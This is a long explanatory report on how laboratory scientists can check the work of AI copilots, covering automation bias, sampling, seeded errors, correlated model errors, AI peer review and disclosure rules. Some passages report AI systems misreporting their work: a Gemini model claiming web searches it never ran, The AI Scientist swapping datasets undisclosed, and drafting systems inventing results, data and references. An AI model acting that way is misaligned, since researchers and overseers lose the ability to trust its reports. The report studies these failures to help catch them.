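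In Active Site's laboratory trial, participants often used the wrong DNA after getting bad advice. The trial is one of the closest substitutes for direct evidence, but the participants were novices. The researchers also didn't vary the advice, so nobody knows how many participants would have chosen the wrong DNA anyway.

The medical results are good evidence that training and experience won't fully protect scientists either, but they are a much weaker guide to how large the effect will be. A scientist often has days to check a result and can rerun an analysis, which should help her. But she may receive a 30-page report with hundreds of claims, some outside her field, whereas a radiologist judges one diagnosis with the scan in front of her. She may also want her hypothesis to be true, which gives her little reason to look again at a mistake that supports it. The medical experiments mostly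 measure errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so we can't infer much from them about how often she would overlook a missing control or paper.

### Remedies and what they cost

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it works because people have to think about the problem themselves first. The biologist could extract data from five of her 40 papers before opening the copilot's table. At half an hour per paper, this would take two and a half hours. Doing all 40 would take 20 hours and leave no reason to use the copilot, so deciding first makes most sense for a few important choices, such as the main conclusion or whether to exclude a sample. She also has to be willing to change her mind, since her first answer may be wrong.

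The evidence that showing the source passage beside each claim helps people catch errors is mainly indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone. People also defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI mistakes when correcting them took more effort. An extracted number is quick to check when the passage contains it. A passage is less useful for checking a conclusion based on 30 papers, and it can give false reassurance if the study's limitations appear two paragraphs later.

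Longer explanations are a riskier remedy. They take time to read, and in some experiments they have increased over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is useful if it contains a step the reader can test, such as "the treated dishes are in columns 1 to 6". A paragraph on why the result makes biological sense only makes the result more persuasive.

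Displaying uncertainty can direct people's attention to likely errors. Data extraction software, for example, could highlight the entries that change between runs. But highlighting some entries suggests that the others are safe, including any that are wrong in every run, so it could prevent errors of commission while causing errors of omission. The ranked list in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also conveyed uncertainty, though without probabilities, and the radiologists who saw it were the most likely to follow wrong advice.

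The evidence on whether training helps is discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and the physicians in Pakistan made more errors with flawed advice despite their 20-hour course. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support helps doctors more when they have had such training. More specific practice, on a copilot's known failures, may help people recognise those failures. A laboratory would have to repeat this practice as models change, and people who have learned to look for invented references may pay less attention to missing papers.

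Accountability might help if a person has a real stake in the result. Experts doing realistic tasks showed weaker bias than online workers, which fits this idea, but the experts also knew more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accountability. Adding a second signature isn't dependable, because each person may assume the other has checked. Fear of blame can also lead people to spend hours on harmless details or reject good advice.

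Even a scientist who feels responsible for catching errors has other demands on her time. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a researcher who divides her time between projects. In simplified form, she keeps improving a paper until another hour on it is worth less than an hour on something else. Suppose the first hour of extra checks is worth 8 units to her, the second 4, the third 2 and the fourth 1. If an hour on her next project is worth 1.5, she checks for three hours. If a copilot speeds up the next project so that an hour on it is worth 3, she stops checking after two.

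In the model, the scientist does less thorough work even though the AI never adds errors. The effect reverses if the AI speeds up optional improvements, such as a sensitivity analysis. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a laboratory should invest in faster checks as well as faster drafts. Otherwise, asking scientists to use the time they save to check more goes against their incentives.

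### Loss of skill and illusions of understanding

People who check work but seldom do it get less practice at the skill that checking requires. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, becoming less proficient after exposure to AI assistance. Emami and colleagues cite a study in which relying on AI coding assistants reduced people's conceptual understanding, and see the greatest risk for junior researchers, who may never acquire the skill. A laboratory can have students do some analyses without AI, but this work will take longer, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.

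Losing a skill matters less if nobody needs it. Few scientists can still do long calculations by hand, and research hasn't suffered much. The skills to protect are the ones people still need for checking, such as recognising unhealthy cells or knowing which readings are independent.

Scientists may also fail to notice how little they understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools appeal to scientists as a way to overcome human limitations, but can exploit those same limitations and produce three illusions of understanding.

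A scientist with an illusion of explanatory depth believes she understands something better than she does. For example, a biologist may be able to repeat her copilot's account of drug resistance but not predict what would happen at half the dose. Scientists with an illusion of exploratory breadth consider only the hypotheses that suit AI tools but believe they are considering every testable one. If the biologist's copilot works from gene-activity data, she may never think of a cause that such data can't reveal. AI reflects its training data and its developers, but scientists with an illusion of objectivity assume that it has no point of view or represents every point of view. Crockett told Scientific American that describing these tools as humanlike or superhuman encourages misplaced trust.

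This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics, which is consistent with the illusion of breadth but doesn't show that the scientists believed they had covered everything. A scientist can test for the illusion of depth more easily, by writing down what she expects before the copilot reruns an analysis with one condition changed. If she can't make a prediction, or is often wrong, she probably doesn't understand the analysis well enough to check it.

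### The cost of refusing good advice

Scientists misunderstood their own results before they had copilots, and they make mistakes when they extract data or check formal mathematics by hand. A fair comparison therefore has to count the errors people make without AI.

People can also trust AI too little. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the subject, people overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. In an experiment with German academic theses, cited in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false. This kind of distrust leads people to penalise good work without finding any errors.

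*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently missed much of what it could offer. But the model worked from written cases in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts.

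Even someone who is prone to automation bias can do better with advice than without it. If a is the share of advice that is right, R is her accuracy with right advice and W is her accuracy with wrong advice, then:

Accuracy with advice = a·R + (1 − a)·W

Suppose a scientist is right 70% of the time alone, 90% of the time with right advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. If 80% of the advice is right, her overall accuracy rises to 80%, even though wrong advice makes her much less accurate. If only 60% is right, she does no better than she would alone. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so the advice could still do more harm than good if it led to a few mistakes that ruined irreplaceable samples.

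How readily people should accept AI output also depends on the task. Most AI-written cloning plans failed in Benchling's simulator, so accepting such plans unchecked would be reckless. Rejecting a well-tested script for converting files, however, would waste hours. A laboratory that plants errors to test its checkers should also count how often they reject correct output, because a checker who rejects everything would catch every error.

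## Building a checking routine for a laboratory

A laboratory can't check everything a copilot produces, so it needs to know roughly how many errors remain after its checks. A workable routine has seven steps: listing the outputs by how serious an error would be, running exact software checks, comparing independent runs, checking a sample of the rest, sending disputed and high-consequence items to a named expert, recording the outcome, and repeating the tests when the model changes.

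Suppose the biologist with the glioma cells asks her copilot 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 50 papers, such as whether the study used cells taken from patients. If each of the 1,000 answers takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 50 hours.

### Listing outputs by consequence

The laboratory first sorts its outputs by the loss a missed error would cause, which is the L in the formula for delegating tasks.

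| Loss from a missed error | Example | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | A reading list for a group meeting | Software checks |
| Days of work, or a wrong figure in a draft | Values extracted for a background table | Software checks, repeated runs and a random sample |
| Injury, irreplaceable samples or a wrong published conclusion | A protocol for the tumour samples | All of these, and an expert reads every item |

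How an output will be used matters more than its type. Eighteen of the biologist's questions only fill in a background table. The answers to the other two, whether the study used patients' cells and whether the drug killed those cells, will decide her next experiment, so she will have an expert read all 100 of them.

### Running exact software checks

Software can check all 1,000 judgements in seconds. It can confirm that every question has an answer, that each answer is "yes" or "no", and that each supporting quotation appears word for word in the paper. A person still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the answer.

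These checks should run automatically, because an agent that has the right tools may not use them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, then tested 12 AI reviewing systems. One was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, which could run code and download papers. When asked in one sentence to referee the astrophysics papers, it wrote no scripts and caught 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 61.0%, including 91.1% of the numerical errors.

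But even with those instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught only 26.7% of the planted citation errors. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, must read the cited papers and caught 46.7%. Requiring this reading gave no clear advantage on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature better. All the models tested now have newer versions.

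### Comparing independent runs

The biologist next asks her 1,000 questions five times, in separate sessions. Suppose all five runs agree on 850 questions, split 4–1 on 100 and 3–2 on 50. The table applies the agreement rates that Romanov and colleagues measured for yes-or-no questions about organoid papers, and counts a mismatch with the human reviewers as an error.

| Split | Judgements | Majority answer right | Expected errors |
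|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 850 | 93.2% | 58 |
| 4–1 | 100 | 65.0% | 35 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 55.2% | 22 |
| **All** | **1,000** | | **115** |

A disputed judgement is more than five times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one, so she should read the 150 disputed ones first. If she stops there, she will miss about half of the 115 errors, because about 58 of them are in the unanimous judgements.

That pile could contain a much higher share of errors if the questions were harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested AI answers to medical questions. When all eight candidate answers agreed, they were still wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three sets of questions and 79% of the time on the hardest set. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was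 still wrong 48% of the time. Those questions were difficult and GPT-4.1 is old, so the biologist's error rate should be lower, but she can find out only by checking some of the pile.

Asking the model to argue with itself is a poor substitute. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it retrieved counter-evidence worked better, changing 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. At those rates, about 12 wrong answers and 35 right ones in the biologist's unanimous pile would change. The changed answers would be worth reading, since about one in four would have been wrong originally, but most of the wrong answers would stay the same.

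*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) makes a similar distinction for website audits. People can use disagreement between models to decide which cases to review first, but they can't close a case just because the models agree.

### Sampling the rest

Random sampling gives an estimate of how many errors remain in the items that nobody will read in full. If a share p of the items is wrong and someone checks n of them:

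Chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate | 20 checks | 50 checks | 149 checks | 299 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Someone who checks 50 items and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned fairly little about a 2% error rate, because she had a 36% chance of seeing no errors anyway. The same formula gives an upper limit after a clean sample. Setting the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

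Highest plausible error rate = 3/n, with 95% confidence

After 60 clean checks the rate is probably below 5%, and after 150 it is probably below 2%.

The expert will read the 85 or so unanimous answers to the two important questions, which leaves 765 unanimous answers. The biologist uses a random number generator to choose 100 of these, spread across all 50 papers because a model that misreads a paper may get most of the answers about that paper wrong. If she finds seven errors, about as many as expected from the agreement rates, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 14%, or roughly 20 to 105 errors in the 765.

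She should decide before sampling what error rate she can accept. If seven in 100 is too many, she can read the rest or look for a common cause. If five of the seven came from one badly worded question, for example, she could reword it and run it again.

### Measuring the checker with seeded errors

The sampling formulas assume that the checker recognises every error she sees. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in the material, measure how often she does. A colleague plants 20 errors in a copy of the table and keeps a list. The biologist catches 15 of them, or 75%, and also finds nine real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones:

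Real errors in total = real errors found / share of seeded errors caught = 9/0.75 = 12

About three real errors probably remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 seeded errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The total number of real errors could therefore be between 10 and 18, even before allowing for luck in how many she found.

Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence of accuracy when the checker misses some errors. If a checker who catches every error finds none in 150 items, the error rate is probably below 2%. If the checker catches only 75% of errors, that limit rises to 2.7%.

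Good seeded errors are hard to make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the errors in the first attempt were so easy to find that the AI models caught nearly all of them. The final set also included deletions, such as a missing sentence about how a study calculated its main measure. If seeded errors are easier to find than real ones, the catch rate will look too high and the estimate of remaining errors will be too low.

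A second person should confirm that each planted error really is one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 of the errors that its software had planted in papers and found that 33 were valid, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. The planted errors should also cover several kinds of mistake, with a separate catch rate for each, because a checker who is good at numbers may be poor at citations. Afterwards, the colleague deletes the copy so that the planted errors can't reach the real data.

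The same method works for AI checkers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. People reviewed 316 flags from papers with at least one potentially serious flag and confirmed 263 of them (83%). The checker also caught 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers. These figures suggest about 4.7 × 0.83/0.60, or 6.5, real mistakes per paper, most of them minor, though the 83% may not hold for papers without a potentially serious flag.

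### Shared blind spots

A second checker helps only if she catches errors that the first one missed:

Share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors will get past both. But if the second catches only half of what the first missed, 10% will. A laboratory can measure how often both miss the same error by giving them the same set of deliberately planted errors, though 20 would be too few. About one of the 20 would get past both checkers in the first case and two in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

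AI checkers often miss the same errors. The best of the 11 systems in Litvak's results caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Their combined total was 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that they were missing. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

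Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

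When one model grades another, both can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the most confident mistakes of a specialised grading model. Language models judging the same cases repeated the mistakes in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were unrelated.

Agreement between models can also reveal mistakes in the reference answers, as it did for the calcium-binding table. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of the questions in a test about images, all usable model answers agreed with each other but not with the official answer. It treats these questions only as candidates for human review, because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

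The second check should work differently from the first. If a language model has already reviewed a table, a script that recomputes the totals or a person who starts from the original papers is more likely to find what the first check missed than another language model. To catch omissions, the checker can use a written list of direct questions, such as "Where does the paper list the samples it excluded?"

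### AI reviewers as error finders

Even with these blind spots, AI reviewers find many errors that people have missed, and they have improved quickly. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model tested, o3, found 21.1% of these errors, but only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. It raised about 15 other flags for every match, although a few of those may have been real errors missing from the list.

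Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer systems on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. These results probably overstate the improvement since o3, because the newer test left out duplicated figures, which o3 never found, and used a more lenient grader. In the original study, o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors when given four attempts.

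The table gives the best result from each test. All the models now have newer versions.

| Test | Errors | Best system | Errors caught | Flags judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 real | o3 | 21.1% | 93.9% matched no known error |
| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | 90 planted | GPT-5 checker | 60.0% | 16.8% |
| Jayaram and colleagues, June 2026 | 29 real, mathematical | Google's tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | Not part of the score |
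| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Planted, eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 177 planted, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 13% |

The last two false-alarm rates may be too low, because they count only flags that AI judges considered clearly false, not ambiguous ones. They also combine kinds of flag with very different false-alarm rates. Across the leading systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general problems.

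Human reviewers also make incorrect criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Criticisms from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for the worst. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct.

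But the AI reviewers repeated one another more often than the human reviewers did. Two criticisms of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time when they came from different AI systems, compared with 3% for different people. Part of this gap may be because each AI system could make at most five criticisms, which would steer them all towards the main problems. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI system would reduce the variety of criticisms only a little, but replacing all of them would reduce it a lot.

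A model that flags errors in nearly every paper doesn't help a laboratory decide what to read, because the laboratory needs to know which errors would change a result. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that one open model flagged "clear errors" in almost every published article it was given. Those flags may be correct, since Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers and people confirmed most of the flags they examined.

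Most of the work in using an AI reviewer is reading its comments. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents but wrote an average of 51 comments per paper, which would take nearly two hours to go through at two minutes each. Repeated runs make this worse. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. Someone would have to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find one critical error on average.

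### Sending items to a named expert

The expert reads the disputed items, everything in the high-consequence group, and any AI flag that could change a result. The laboratory should record the name of one person responsible for checking each kind of output, so that nobody assumes someone else has checked it. That person needs the relevant knowledge, time set aside for the work, and the authority to stop an experiment. They should read the paper and answer the question before seeing the models' votes, which reduces the risk of over-reliance.

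For the biologist's 1,000 judgements, the work comes to:

| Group | Items read | Expected errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 150 | 57 |
| Unanimous, but important to her next experiment | 85 | 6 |
| Random sample of the other unanimous answers | 100 | 7 |
| **Total** | **335** | **70** |

This takes about 17 hours instead of 50. If the readers recognise every error, about 45 errors will remain, all in the background table. If they catch only 75%, about 63 will remain, and about three will probably be in the 100 answers that decide her next experiment. A second reader may be worth the time for those 100 answers.

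Experts also disagree. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct. If two experts in the laboratory disagree about an answer, they should record both views and rewrite the question before the next run, because the wording may have caused the disagreement.

### Keeping a record

A laboratory should record where each result came from and what people or programs did to it. Without this record, nobody can tell which results to recheck after someone discovers an error.

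| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Model, version, settings and date of each run | The same product name can refer to different models |
| The full prompt, including saved instructions | An outdated instruction affects every output that used it |
| Sources, with file versions and search dates | A database or preprint may change |
| Code, logs and every output, including failed runs | The final version doesn't show what someone discarded |
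| Each change, who made it and why | Someone may need to reverse it |
| Who checked which items, how, and what they found | This gives error rates, catch rates and false alarms |

The first row is easy to neglect. Ding's study of agreement between runs analysed 265,000 answers, but nobody had logged the exact model versions or run times, and they could not be recovered. Ding had to repeat part of the experiment with a recorded version to check that the main pattern held. Litvak found that several model names carry no date and that the companies update the models behind them, while the two commercial reviewing tools gave no version. In such cases, the date of the run is the only clue to which version produced a result.

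Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Luo and colleagues tested an AI checker on flawed projects and found that logs matter for checking too.

### Repeating the tests when the model changes

A new model can be better overall but worse at one step. Romanov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro searched the web well when it wrote its own prompts. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently did not search, though its output usually stated that it had. A laboratory that had stopped checking whether searches took place would have had no warning of this failure.

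The biologist can keep 100 judgements whose answers an expert has confirmed, including some easy ones, some difficult ones and some that an earlier model got wrong. She reruns them whenever the model, the prompt or the saved instructions change, and every month or so in case a company has updated the model without notice. This will reveal a serious failure but not a small decline, since a drop from 95 correct answers to 90 could easily be due to chance. She should also look at which answers changed, because five new errors on the same question are more worrying than five scattered ones.

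She should keep these answers out of prompts and shared files so the copilot can't look them up. She also needs to measure the agreement rates, the sample and the catch rate for AI checkers again, because a model that makes fewer errors may make ones that are harder to notice.

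## Writing up, disclosure and responsibility

Writing up a study passes on to readers any errors that the laboratory's checks missed, and it can add new ones. A copilot that corrects grammar starts from sentences the scientist has already written, but one that drafts the methods and results must rely on the files and notes it receives to describe what happened in the laboratory.

### Editing and drafting

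The biologist might write, "Silencing the gene made cells from two of the three patients more sensitive to the drug," and her copilot might shorten this to "Silencing the gene sensitised patient-derived cells to the drug." The new sentence omits that the effect appeared in only two of the three patients. Software can mark every change in a language edit, and she can check the marked passages for lost numbers, conditions and expressions of doubt.

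Marked changes don't help with checking a translation, because every sentence changes. In *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*, the Tsinghua University chemist Ma Dongxin describes a student's English manuscript whose grammar was correct but whose wording didn't suit an academic paper. Ma had AI translate it back into Chinese, which read smoothly, and the student then explained that the first draft was in Chinese. Ma lets students use AI for outlines, grammar and polishing, but not for ghostwriting. Gao Zefeng, a physicist at Renmin University, encourages students to use AI for code but has them analyse the results and write the paper without it.

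Drafting is riskier because a model may fill gaps with whatever such papers usually contain. A draft of the biologist's methods might state that her cells tested negative for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, and that the person counting the surviving cells didn't know which dishes had received the drug. A reviewer would find both statements reassuring. But if she counted the cells herself and never ran the test, the paper would describe work that nobody did, and reviewers couldn't tell from the manuscript. She has to compare each sentence of the methods with her lab notebook and delete any unrecorded step. It is safer to give the copilot her own list of steps and tell it to leave a visible gap wherever a detail is missing.

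In computational work, people can check the text against the code. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes an audit in which write-ups from other AI research systems often described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the code was simple. Up to 21% of the other systems' references were invented. Google's system had no invented references, because it retrieves every reference instead of writing it from memory. Google designed both the audit and the system that came first in it, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the mismatches between text and code.

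*Paper Pilot* (2026), which presents a tool for drafting manuscripts, also uses ordinary software instead of language models to fetch and verify citations. The tool comes with a checklist for human approval, a scheme for classifying claims and a template for an audit log.

### Google's test of AI-written papers

In August 2026, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* reported a test of complete papers written by Co-Scientist. Thirty experts wrote 450 reviews without knowing which system had produced each paper. They reviewed 150 papers, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised press coverage of the study.

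Google had added two safeguards. One penalised the system for fabrication and plagiarism. The other compared the numerical claims in a draft with logs of the code's output and removed statements that didn't match.

| | Co-Scientist with safeguards | Co-Scientist without them | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely invented data | 0% | Not given | 44% |
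| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | Not given | 60% |

The percentages are consistent with 50 papers per system. If so, 4% is two papers, and the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The drop from 46% is still far too large to be due to chance. Newer Gemini models have since come out.

Samuel Schmidgall, the study's lead author, named two remaining problems: methods sections that didn't match the code, and selective reporting. Comparing numbers with a log can expose an invented accuracy score, but it is much less likely to expose an invented step with no number attached, or a genuine result chosen from ten because it looked best. Bench work often has no log, since no file records whether someone mixed a tube properly. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a copilot would invent results or methods in a paper about cells.

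Peer review cannot be relied on to catch problems that earlier checks miss. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that The AI Scientist was the first AI system to have an original research paper accepted by peer review. Luo and colleagues found that the system's second version replaced datasets, sometimes without disclosing it.

### Rules for authors and applicants

Journals agree that an AI system can't be an author and that the human authors answer for everything in the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

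These organisations agree less about disclosure. The table lists the main requirements in policies they introduced between 2023 and 2026. Policies change often, so authors should read the current version before submitting.

| Organisation | What to disclose | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Writing help in the acknowledgements, and analysis or figures in the methods | Authors must also describe the use in the cover letter |
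| *Nature* journals | Use beyond copy editing, normally in the methods | Most AI-generated images are off limits |
| *Science* journals | The tool, its version and the full prompt | AI-generated images need an editor's permission |
| arXiv | Significant use, following the norms of the field | Penalties for unchecked AI content, and since October 2026 a cap of two papers a month per submitter |
| European Commission | Substantial use | Its "living guidelines" are advice, not law |
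| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | No general statement required | No applications that AI has substantially developed, and at most six a year per lead investigator |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Applicants are encouraged to state how they used AI | Reviewers may not upload proposals to unapproved tools |

The same language edit may therefore need no declaration in *Nature* but disclosure of the full prompt in *Science*. The European Commission judges AI use by its effect on the research. Basic writing help doesn't count as substantial use, but interpreting data, reviewing the literature or forming hypotheses can. A laboratory that has recorded its prompts and model versions can meet any of these requirements. The publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen adopted a similar rule for its contributors in August 2026. They must disclose how and when they used AI, and which model,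 according to *No. 023* (Torres, 2026).

Enforcement is easiest when the evidence is public. Anyone can show that a cited paper doesn't exist, and the best-known sanctions, such as the *PNAS* retraction and the ACL's rejections, followed invented references. An editor usually can't prove that a copilot drafted a paragraph, let alone that nobody checked it against a notebook. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) reports that AIP Publishing, the American Physical Society and IOP Publishing have piloted AI-driven citation checks. These checks should catch more invented references but not invented methods.

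Resnik and Hosseini (2026), cited in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), argue that invented citations may be research misconduct when citations function as data. An example would be a review that counts how many studies support a treatment. US federal rules treat intentional, knowing or reckless fabrication as misconduct, but exclude honest error. An author who never opened any of the cited papers might struggle to claim honest error.

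### Regulated laboratories

Laboratories that produce evidence for regulators have to show who checked what. Good laboratory practice covers the safety studies that companies submit to regulators, such as toxicity tests of a new chemical. One named person, the study director, signs the final report and takes responsibility for the validity of the data. A quality assurance team that took no part in the study inspects the report to confirm that it describes the methods completely and that the results match the raw data. This inspection would probably catch the invented mycoplasma test, because someone outside the study would look for a record of it.

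Rules on manufacturing medicines may also restrict the choice of model. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. For tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out language models. In less critical tasks, trained and qualified staff must ensure that a language model's output is suitable.

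An expert in the manufacturing process must approve a description of what a permitted model will do before testing begins. Staff then test the model on data not used to train it, and it must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Consultation drafts can change, so manufacturers should check the annex's current status and wording before relying on these requirements.

The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models whose output supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, the decision depends less on a model that checks how full each vial is if staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials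 before release. Staff then plan tests to match the risk, run them, document any departures from the plan and decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

The FDA draft doesn't cover drug discovery, or the use of AI to write a submission when this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of the results. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance told Buntz that companies' own rule is to send nothing straight from a model to an agency. "These models are used for drafting reports, not for the final version," he said. Sapio's software logs what the scientist, the AI and any outside tools each contributed to a record, which the scientist signs.

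### Confidential material

To draft or check a paper, a copilot needs access to the manuscript and to data that may not be public. The risk of exposing this material depends on the account as much as on the model. Some consumer services may keep conversations or use them for training, depending on their terms and settings, while a contract with the laboratory's institution can forbid both. It is therefore a concern that bench scientists in Sapio's survey used personal accounts, even if every answer they received was correct.

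Running a model on the laboratory's own computers keeps the files there, but an agent that searches the web can still reveal what is in them. A query that combines an unpublished gene, a drug and the effect a biologist found could reveal her main result to the search company. She can switch off web access while the agent works on unpublished data, or approve each query before the agent sends it.

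Patient data need more protection, and removing names is often not enough. A rare tumour, an age and a hospital may identify one person. In the United States, a hospital generally needs a specific contract with an AI company before sending it identifiable health records. European law treats health data as a special category that requires its own legal justification. Researchers also have to respect what the patients agreed to, and an ethics committee may need to approve the new use of the data.

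Participants in a 2025 workshop described in Issues in Science and Technology found problems with model bias when language models removed identifying details from clinical data to protect patients' privacy. They also raised concerns about accuracy and accountability in AI-generated consent documents for clinical trials. Someone responsible for the trial should compare every sentence of such a document with the approved protocol, because patients will rely on what it says, such as whether a procedure is optional.

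A manuscript under peer review belongs to someone else, so the ICMJE tells reviewers not to upload one to software that can't guarantee confidentiality. The NIH bars its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. According to Torres, Xuegong Zhang argued in *Nature* in August 2026 that blanket bans on AI in peer review are impossible to monitor, and that journals should offer structured AI support and keep reviewers accountable. A tool inside the journal's own system could solve the confidentiality problem, but the reviewer would still have to judge the paper. Until a journal offers one, a reviewer who wants AI help should ask the editor first.

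### Who answers for the paper

Human authors should be responsible for everything in a paper because a reader who finds an error needs someone who can explain it, correct it and, if necessary, retract the paper. A copilot can't do this reliably, and it faces no consequences if the paper is wrong. If authors could pass part of the blame to their software, those who checked least would benefit most. Scientists are already responsible for results they get from instruments they couldn't build and statistical packages whose code they have never read.

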